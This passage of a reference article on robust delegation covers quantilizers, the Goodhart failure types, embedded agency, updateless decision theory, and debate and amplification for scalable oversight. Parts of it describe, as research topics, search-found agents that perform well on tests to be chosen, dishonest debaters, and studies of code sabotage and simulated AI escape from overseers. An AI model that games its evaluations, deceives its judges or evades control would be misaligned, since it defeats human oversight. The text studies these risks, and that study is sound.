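If typical actions are safe and extreme ones are not, the agent could optimize a little and stop. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an exact version of this idea, called the quantilizer. It needs a distribution of actions that the trustor trusts, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $f$, and picks at random from those according to the trusted distribution.

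The trustor has to know one thing about errors, namely that the proxy overestimates the value of actions in the trusted distribution by at most $c$ on average. It need not know which actions the proxy gets wrong. In the worst case, all the error falls on the top fraction, so the quantilizer's own choice is overestimated by at most $c/f$ on average. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and $c$ is 0.02, so the overestimates add up to at most 20:

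| Fraction kept | Actions kept | Their average proxy score | Worst average overestimate | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 7 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 8.5 | 20 | −11.5 |

A trustor who can accept an average overestimate of up to $r$ sets $f = c/r$. If $r$ is 0.5, $f$ is 0.04 and the quantilizer picks from the top 40 actions. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit scores higher on the proxy.

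The proxy score in the table keeps improving as $f$ shrinks, so anyone who watches only that score will be tempted to keep going, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that the failure may come suddenly. They also ask how anyone would estimate $c$ and where the trusted distribution would come from. In practice, it usually comes from a model trained to predict what trusted people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related safeguard, which penalizes a trained agent for straying from such a model. They proved that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy and not the policy itself. Their experiment with a language model suggests that the result is relevant in practice, although they judged the systems of the time too weak to show the failure in full.

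The guarantee also assumes there are no hidden gains, though it covers hidden losses, as Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization*. Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions have a hidden loss of 1,000 and ten others have a hidden gain of 1,000. The errors average zero, yet the top 1% by the proxy could be exactly the ten actions with hidden losses. If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, choosing the top action may be better.

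Repetition also weakens the bound. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions ten times in a row, its sequence belongs to a set that the trusted distribution would produce only once in ten billion tries. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, the worst case grows by a factor of ten billion.

For delegation, the most important objection to quantilization is that it may not tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. It ranks possible successors by the proxy, and a successor that maximizes the proxy will rank high. MIRI's account of Taylor's paper offers a partial defence, which is that a quantilizer will seldom hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That defence is weak where building optimizers is ordinary, as it is for software engineers. The encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes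 the idea, as many people do, more as a tool for thinking about the problem than as a design to build.

### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal because the proxy does not cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, so someone who sees many umbrellas can infer rain, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain.

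Causal Goodhart is easy to recognize because it disappears when one only selects cases that already have a high proxy value. For example, choosing the days with the most umbrellas finds rainy days.

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams of how an intervention can break the connection:

- **The proxy and the goal share a cause.** Pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of the correlation goes, and a score on one test then predicts the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, but further effort of the same kind yields less.
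- **The goal affects the proxy through something in between.** Fires lead to emergency calls, and calls add to a monthly total. A fire service that cuts the phone lines lowers the total without preventing any fires.
- **Someone sets the proxy directly.** A teacher rewrites the marks. The marks no longer measure learning, and nobody has learned anything.

A proxy can fail even when its user is right about the causes. A planner may understand perfectly how wind speed determines a good site for windmills, but build so many that they slow the wind and make the once-accurate model wrong.

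The remedy is to find out what causes what before intervening. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026) argues that a proxy should be judged by whether improving it brings a matching improvement in the goal, rather than by its correlation with the goal.

The trustor's task is hard because its evidence comes from before the trustee acted. Demski and Garrabrant connect the problem with decision theory, since the trustee has to predict what would happen if it took actions it may never take, including actions that depend on its own later decisions. Even with a correct theory of such predictions, Bayesian learning offers little guarantee of good actions unless realizability holds, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

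### Adversarial Goodhart

In the remaining type, another agent with different goals makes the proxy worse. This is what most people have in mind when they cite Goodhart. It is also close to Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

Sometimes the person who sets a proxy also gives others the motive to game it. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which left more cobras than before.

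An adversary can exploit a proxy without falsifying anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give a formula for a subtler case, which the following example roughly illustrates. A council awards a contract to the bid with the highest score, and the score rewards both quality and polished presentation. Half the bids are polished and half are local, and polish is unrelated to location. A lobbyist who wants a local firm to win persuades the plain local bidders and the polished outside bidders to withdraw. Half of the remaining bids are still local and every score is accurate, but all the polished bids are now local, so the highest score will probably go to a local firm. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets. Market operators set prices by a known formula, and power companies such as Enron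 could legally raise prices by choosing when to shut plants for maintenance.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can face adversaries even when it is only trusting its future self or building its own helper, because a large enough search will find some. Suppose a trustor searches a vast set of programs for the one that scores best on a test. If the set is rich enough, it will include agents with goals of their own, though nobody put them there, and some of those would recognize the test and do well on it in order to be chosen. During the test, their scores would not distinguish them from programs that are good at the task for the right reasons.

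The remedies are poor. Keeping the proxy secret may work against employees but probably won't work against something much more intelligent. Garrabrant also considered choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. For example, if the goal is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan that first builds a hostile superintelligence may lose to one that just builds a rocket. He did not recommend this, because the acceleration of the fastest rocket would probably kill its passengers, which is extremal Goodhart again. Demski later argued that a solution seems to need randomization, as in games where a predictable player loses. Quantilizers randomize, which is one reason he takes them seriously.

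### Rising optimization power

Demski and Garrabrant claim that regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial failures appear roughly in that order as optimization gets stronger. Regressional failure comes first because any selection by an imperfect proxy picks up some noise. Causal failures require an agent that changes things as well as choosing among them. Extremal failures require an agent strong enough to leave the familiar range. Adversaries inside a search appear only when the search is powerful enough to find them, and they have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

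The order is an unproven rule of thumb. It fits an optimizer working alone better than a regulator surrounded by clever people. A coach who picks players by height is not a powerful optimizer, yet candidates may lie about their height from the first day. Whatever the exact order, a trustor that has dealt with every failure it can see in a weak trustee may have dealt only with the types that appear early.

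A proxy can also stop tracking the goal without leaving anyone worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when optimizing a proxy does harm, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

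In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, the true value is $x + y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the true value is about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a value of 6, but a gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a value of 4. Neth concludes that harm is certain in the long run if the proxy omits a feature that is now above its minimum and matters so much that losing it would make things worse than they are today, however much the other features improved.

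The same paper calls it sensible to stop optimizing as soon as things get worse, but this depends on someone noticing. That can be hard, since effects may come late and people often use a proxy because they cannot measure the goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that improves on the present state of things if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It supports using proxies with weak optimizers, but is little help to a trustor who wants the strongest trustee available.

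### Criticism of the taxonomy

Researchers still use the four types. For instance, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them as the standard division. But whether the four types belong together is disputed.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. A seven-foot player is better on average than a six-foot-three player, and height is as imperfect a measure after the coach uses it as it was before. The objection fits the simple model, in which the expected value of $V$ is half of $U$ at every level and so keeps rising with $U$.

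However, it does not fit every model of the form $U = V + X$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors are normally distributed, the law holds only very weakly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose that $V$ is normal with variance 1 and that the error is usually zero, but one time in a thousand it is a random number between 0 and 1,000. An option that scores 4 then has an expected value of about 4, while one that scores 500 almost certainly scored that high because of the error and has an expected value of about 0. The coach's method breaks down here even though nobody has intervened, cheated or changed the rules. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the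 same comparison to separate benign, weak and strong forms of the law. The regressional type therefore includes both ordinary disappointment and real collapse.

The boundaries between other types are also loose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these effects in learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and they treat the causal type as a generalization of the regressional one. Demski and Garrabrant could not decide whether wireheading is extremal, causal or a fifth type.

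The other main complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* notes that the other types describe statistical relationships, while the adversarial type describes who is involved and groups very different cases together. An executive who inflates reported earnings to win a bonus corrupts the information. A trained agent that learned to leave a room immediately, because staying risked penalties and leaving carried none, was responding without deception to a badly designed reward.

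Manheim similarly wrote, in a comment on MIRI's chapter, that nothing special happens to metrics or models when several agents are involved, and that the same three failures recur. His 2018 paper shows how this can happen without ill will. Suppose a lake's fish stock collapses if people take more than 100 tonnes a year, and three companies each take 40. Each catch would be safe alone, and each company can see from its records that bigger catches have meant bigger profits. Together they take 120 tonnes and the stock collapses, which is an extremal failure.

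If he is right, the taxonomy has three mechanisms and a separate question about who triggers them. That question still matters to a trustor, because a correction for random error does not protect against an agent that chooses the errors. Manheim adds that competition, shared resources and poor coordination can make these failures much worse in practice. He attributes the difficulty to agents having to rely on small models of a complex world that contains other agents and themselves.

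## One problem instead of three: the 2018 argument

Demski and Garrabrant think Goodhart's law threatens even an agent that builds no successor and simply goes on learning. This makes sense only if going on learning is itself a kind of delegation. MIRI's chapter argues for this in a few sentences, which amount to the following:

1. An embedded agent is part of the world, and it consists of parts that can change.
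2. Its later self will therefore be one more part of the world, which its present actions affect and which may or may not pursue its present goals.
3. The same is true of any successor it builds.
4. For its goals to be served later, the agent has to make sure that whatever acts later pursues them.
5. Keeping its own goals over time and building a successor that shares them are therefore the same task.
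6. They look like different tasks only on the dualistic view, which sets the agent apart from the world.

Expected utility makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that what Emmy, the embedded agent of the first section, does today matters only through what is in control tomorrow. Write $m$ for whatever that is. Then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid a)\; E[U \mid m]$$

For Alexei, the video game player, $m$ is always Alexei, so the sum has only one term and he can ignore it. Emmy's actions can change $m$. Suppose she manages a reservoir and has found a better program for the job. She could install it over her present program, or install it on a new computer and switch herself off. Either way, the same program controls the reservoir tomorrow, with the same chance of a flood, so the two actions have the same expected utility. Neither action counts as "staying herself" in the formula. Doing nothing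 also puts a program in charge tomorrow, her present one plus whatever it learns overnight.

Parts of this picture were older. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* credits Orseau and Ring with extensive work in 2011 and 2012 on agents embedded in their environments, and notes that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work create their successors in the environment. Demski and Garrabrant added the claim that dualism makes the problems look separate.

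### Garrabrant's defence

Garrabrant worried that readers would miss this point. In a comment posted the day MIRI's chapter appeared in November 2018, he noted that it opens with agents that grow and must stay stable, but then mostly discusses an initial agent and its successor. Earlier chapters in the series had covered making decisions and modeling the world, which every agent must do. Many agents never choose a successor, so that problem seems less fundamental. Continuing to pursue the same goals over time seems much more basic, and Garrabrant claims that the two problems are the same.

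He also explained that people find this hard to believe because changing oneself is much easier for a human than making a clone and changing the clone. He doesn't consider this difference fundamental. A program can copy itself as easily as it can edit itself, and the two actions may differ by only a line of code. Demski then added a note to the chapter making the same point.

The defence works only for agents that persist over time. A program that reads its input, makes one decision and stops needs a model of the world and a way of choosing, but it has no later self to trust. Robust delegation is therefore not basic to every agent, but it is basic to those that learn or carry out plans, which include nearly all the agents people worry about.

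### What falls under the heading

Garrabrant's 2017 post, *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, gave corrigibility, value learning and informed oversight as examples of robust delegation. An agent is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough information about what a system did, and why, to judge it properly. All three came from work on humans supervising AI. The 2018 list includes them, with value learning listed as "value loading", and adds Vingean reflection, tiling and avoiding Goodhart's law. The first two additions came from work on agents trusting themselves.

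The chapter discusses self-trust, Goodhart's law and value loading at length but doesn't return to corrigibility after listing it. It is not obvious what corrigibility would mean for an agent continuing as itself, since the earlier self that might correct it no longer exists.

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that the problems depend on one another, and these dependencies are useful to know about whether or not the problems are identical.

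### Trust and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if someone took an action, whether or not they take it. Suppose Emmy is choosing a successor, and every town that has used a particular model has prospered. If only rich towns could afford the model, she can't infer from their record what would happen if she handed it her own reservoir. This is causal Goodhart applied to a trustee, so deciding whom to trust requires getting counterfactuals right.

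Reasoning about counterfactuals in turn depends on self-trust. Whether Emmy should buy flour today depends on whether she will bake tomorrow, so to work out what would follow from buying it, she has to predict her later decisions. If she thinks her later self is unreliable, buying flour may be a waste, even though buying it and then baking would be best. A theory of counterfactuals for agents that plan therefore needs an account of how far they can trust themselves.

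Embedded agents have a further difficulty because, as *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* notes, a smart enough agent with access to its own source code can always deduce how it would behave in given conditions. If Emmy can prove that she will not buy the flour, then to ask what would happen if she bought it, she must reason from a premise she knows is false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false premise, so logic gives her no way to pick out the right answer.

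### Planning before the evidence comes in

The next link concerns updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose its responses to all possible observations in advance instead of choosing each action after seeing the evidence. The standard example used to motivate it is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

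Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. After the agent has seen tails, paying simply costs 100 dollars. An agent that decides afresh at that point will refuse, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. If the earlier self could rewrite itself, it would, so this way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent pays, and its earlier and later selves never disagree. Garrabrant called updatelessness basically the only known way to build an agent that has no reason to change how it makes decisions.

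But it requires a great deal of the earlier self. If $A$ is the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations, an ordinary agent chooses from $A$, whereas an updateless one chooses from the functions $O \to A$, of which there are

$$|A|^{|O|}$$

With 4 actions and 100 possible observations, there are $4^{100}$ functions from observations to actions, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. In everyday problems the agent can avoid searching through them by finding the best action for each observation separately. That fails in counterfactual mugging, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. The earlier agent also has to do the searching, and it is less capable than the later selves it is planning for.

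Garrabrant's 2017 post identifies this as a delegation problem. In the simple models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent is logically omniscient, so it starts out as capable as it will ever be. It writes down a policy, and its later selves follow that policy without thinking. But the coin could be replaced with a distant digit of π, which a realistic agent cannot compute yet but will be able to later. Such an agent will keep discovering mathematical facts, and it cannot list a response to each of them in advance. The best it can do is choose a program to run later, and that program will understand more than it does. So the agent wants a single centre of control that is simple enough to follow at the start and still in charge at the end, but it has to rely on something more capable to carry out its wishes.

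Not everyone accepts that the earlier self should stay in charge. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who has a prior and wants only to maximize expected value according to that prior. But it argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with a bad prior and partly because they coordinate less well with others. If that is right, agreement between earlier and later selves has a drawback. A later self is worth relying on because it knows more, and an agent that binds it too tightly loses some of that benefit.

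### Splitting up the work

The original agent knows too little to plan for everything in advance, and for the same reason it cannot give its successor reliable feedback. One response is to make the original agent more capable while keeping its values, which Demski and Garrabrant call intelligence amplification. In Paul Christiano's proposal, a large tree of simulated copies of the agent splits a hard problem into parts that each copy can manage. Because the tree is made of copies of the agent, nobody has to write down the agent's values for a new machine.

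The agent still has to know how to split the problem without creating harmful subprocesses. Suppose a copy must find a good design for a dam. Because the tree gives it so much computing power, the easiest method is to try an enormous number of designs, or of programs that produce designs, and keep whichever scores best. All the Goodhart failures appear in this kind of search, including programs that do well on the test because it serves their own goals. The agent can therefore end up relying on something it did not choose to trust, even though it delegated only to copies of itself. Demski and Garrabrant leave this risk to their next chapter, on "subsystem alignment", the problem of building one agent out of parts that do not work against each other.

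These links are good reasons to study the problems together. A method for trusting a successor that ignores counterfactuals will lead to wrong conclusions from the successor's record, and a fix for Goodhart's law that does not tile will last only until the first self-improvement. But the links would be equally good reasons if the problems were distinct. A bridge's foundations and deck also constrain each other, yet they are separate engineering problems. The claim that these are all one problem has to rest on the argument about embedded agents.

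### The 2020 revision

In August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version of the work, including the article first published in 2019. Demski felt that the old version often gestured at an idea without really explaining it. According to *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*, the new introduction to robust delegation set out the three cases explicitly, added the comparison with royal succession, highlighted the two sources of difficulty, and put more emphasis on successors much smarter than their makers.

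In its discussion of remedies, the revision also dropped a claim that Bayes estimates were "the end of the story" for regressional Goodhart, and explained quantilizers in much more detail. It connected adversarial Goodhart more clearly to mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers that another optimization process finds or produces.

The revision kept the claim that there is no deep difference between the cases. The comparison with royal succession fits that claim poorly, though, because a monarch and an heir are two separate people.

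### Does the conclusion follow?

Two things can both be part of the environment and still pose different problems. A person's own hand and a stranger's hand are both parts of the environment, but a person moves their own hand with a nerve signal and has to ask the stranger to move the other. The argument shows that an embedded agent cannot take its later self for granted. Concluding that the two tasks are the same also requires assuming that no other difference between a later self and a successor matters, such as what the agent knows about each or how it can influence them.

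The reservoir example meets this extra condition because the same program ends up in control either way. Where the programs differ, the formula still applies, but its terms may be much harder to estimate in one case than in another. The safest reading of the 2018 claim is therefore that every case has the same standard of success, which is how well the thing in control tomorrow serves today's goals. Whether one method could meet that standard in every case depends on how the cases differ.

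Research on self-modification supports this reading. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, for the same reason that Dewey's observation-utility agent keeps its present utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the reward function must not endorse self-modification.

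A chess program that can edit its own code may accept an edit that makes it faster without foreseeing that the edit also makes it favor short games over wins. A program that foresees this and evaluates the edit by its current goal of winning will reject it. Both programs are equally embedded, so embeddedness creates the risk but does not determine whether the goal survives.

A program that meets these conditions would judge a new machine just as it judges an edit to itself, so the 2018 conclusion holds for it. People building an AI do not meet the conditions, because they have no explicit utility function to evaluate predicted futures and often cannot predict how a change in training will alter a system's behavior.

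Everitt and colleagues' result also assumes an agent that optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) instead considers agents that either make slightly suboptimal decisions or have inaccurate knowledge. It finds that inaccurate knowledge does not lead to future misalignment, but imperfect optimization can make alignment deteriorate exponentially as the agent modifies itself.

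Small errors could grow large over time when an agent discounts the future. Suppose an agent values each step's results at 0.9 times those of the step before and overlooks any loss with a present value below 1. It may then accept a change that loses almost $1/0.9^{t}$ at step $t$, which is about 2.9 at step 10, 8.2 at step 20 and 194 at step 50. The agent is nearly perfect by its present valuation, but it can still permit a disaster for its goals in the distant future. Real agents optimize imperfectly, so even one that knows exactly what it wants and never builds a separate successor has reason to be careful about what it becomes.

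## Overseeing a stronger model with debate and task decomposition, from 2018

Machine-learning researchers approached delegation from humans to AI as a problem of feedback. They usually train a system by showing it good answers or by rating its answers, and neither works once a task is too hard for a person to do or to rate. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge or train a more capable system. In 2018, the same year as MIRI's chapter, researchers at OpenAI proposed two such methods, and much of the later work builds on them.

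### Splitting a question among copies

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the tree of copies that Demski and Garrabrant discuss into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A person takes a hard question, splits it into parts, gives each part to a copy of an AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to predict the answers the person and the copies produced together. With copies of the improved system, the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

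One of the test tasks amounts to working out where a given card will be after, say, 13 shuffles. A machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and the person can look up only what a single shuffle does. The person asks one copy of the system where the card will be after 6 shuffles. If the copy answers "position 20", the person asks another copy where a card at position 20 will be after 6 more, and then looks up the last shuffle. At the start of training the copies answer at random. But two or three shuffles need only the look-up, so the system learns those, and with its help the person can work out up to 7 shuffles, then 15, 31 and 63.

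In the experiments, a hand-written program replaced the person. On five tasks of this kind, the system learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. The program had to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

The person applies their own values when combining the answers. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The copies can estimate costs, look for risks and work out which riders each design would serve badly. The person then decides how to weigh cost against reliability, and the system learns that judgement too.

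The method assumes that people can split important questions into parts that help answer them, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give no evidence about this. Mistakes can also build up. A system that was right 99% of the time about two or three shuffles would be right only about 85% of the time about 32 or more, if every mistake carried through. The person's way of splitting a question is also used only to produce training examples. The trained system may reach its answers in a very different way, so a person who understood every step of the tree may not understand the system that learned from it.

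### The debate game

In amplification, the weaker party has to know what to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives that job to an opposing AI system. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports or list everything that matters about the two places. Since each debater attacks the weakest point it can find, one short exchange can stand in for a vast number of possible arguments. This depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues'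 proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If $H$ works alone, it can answer the class of questions known as P. If Alice may hand it a solution to check, as with a finished sudoku, it can settle the larger class NP. If Bob may reply, and Alice may answer him, and so on, then Alice can win on a question $q$ exactly when

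$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This formula is true exactly when Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ rules in her favour. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of statements. So under optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

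Counting primes shows how a weak judge manages this. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must also say how many lie in each half, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Say she claims 15 and 11, when the true counts are 15 and 10. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide that in turn. After about seven rounds she must claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge only had to add a few numbers and test whether one was prime. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds.

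The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the pictures, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance.

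Debate is attractive for delegation because the trustor need not foresee what the trustee will do or understand all of it. The trustor only has to settle the last small disagreement between two systems of equal strength. Irving and colleagues doubted in places that people could do even that. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and some good conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

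### Tests with people and language models

Such methods were hard to test while no AI system broadly outperformed people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

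Bowman and colleagues tried this with an unreliable chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and the other covered stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions, % correct | Story questions, % correct |
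|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People using the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| The same people, voting by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who could question the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. A real overseer would not have that feedback. The participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

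The assistant in that study made mistakes but was not told to mislead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made one side argue for a wrong answer. Two language models read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, while the judge questions it.

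Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more, but less accurate when they made the consultants more persuasive. This is good evidence for having an opponent, at least where debaters can show the judge genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

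In that experiment the judge lacked only information, but people also worry about a trustee that reasons better than they do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks. These included mathematics, logic and science questions in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and even then the judge did better if it could read the text itself. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent.

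Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a trained system would behave. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also some more of the right ones. Neither study trained debaters with rewards based on the judge's verdicts, so neither tested the 2018 hope that training would make honesty the winning strategy.

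### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theory also had a gap. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the lie. But suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show both debaters that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. He has to challenge a range at random and will almost certainly lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up naturally in experiments.

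*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the honest side wins with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out their entire argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates and changes one debater's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the next round examines that part. A human judges the small question at the end. Alice is rewarded only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger for larger errors.

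Suppose Alice splits the range in which the number's smaller factor must lie into ten parts. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever part she picks, Bob's figure is probably off by only ten percentage points, and after another such split by one. Her lie earns her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own in this way against any dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.)

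The price is that an honest prover can lose with a correct but delicate argument. Suppose each part of an argument has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority takes a quarter of those favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. In a ten-step proof that needs every step, $\rho$ is 10. With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest prover can count on an average reward of at least

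$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With three levels, the margin is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof. The estimator has to keep a liar's gains below that margin, and the bound on the computation the estimator needs grows with the inverse square of the margin. The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence than for those that rest on long chains of reasoning.

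Neither debater now has to be able to find every flaw, which removes one unrealistic assumption about the trustee. The theorem still models the trustor's judgement as an oracle, so whatever the human answers to the smallest questions counts as the truth.

### Oversight as the gap grows

Demski and Garrabrant wanted an account that covers arbitrarily capable successors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent: debate, with the judge as guard; Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer; a search for sabotage in computer code; and a simulated escape by an AI from a company's control. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into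 a chance of winning. For a guard with rating $E_G$ and an opponent with rating $E_H$, the guard's chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a guard 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven.

More capable models were better at judging debates, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges. In the sabotage game, capability helped the attackers much more than the inspectors.

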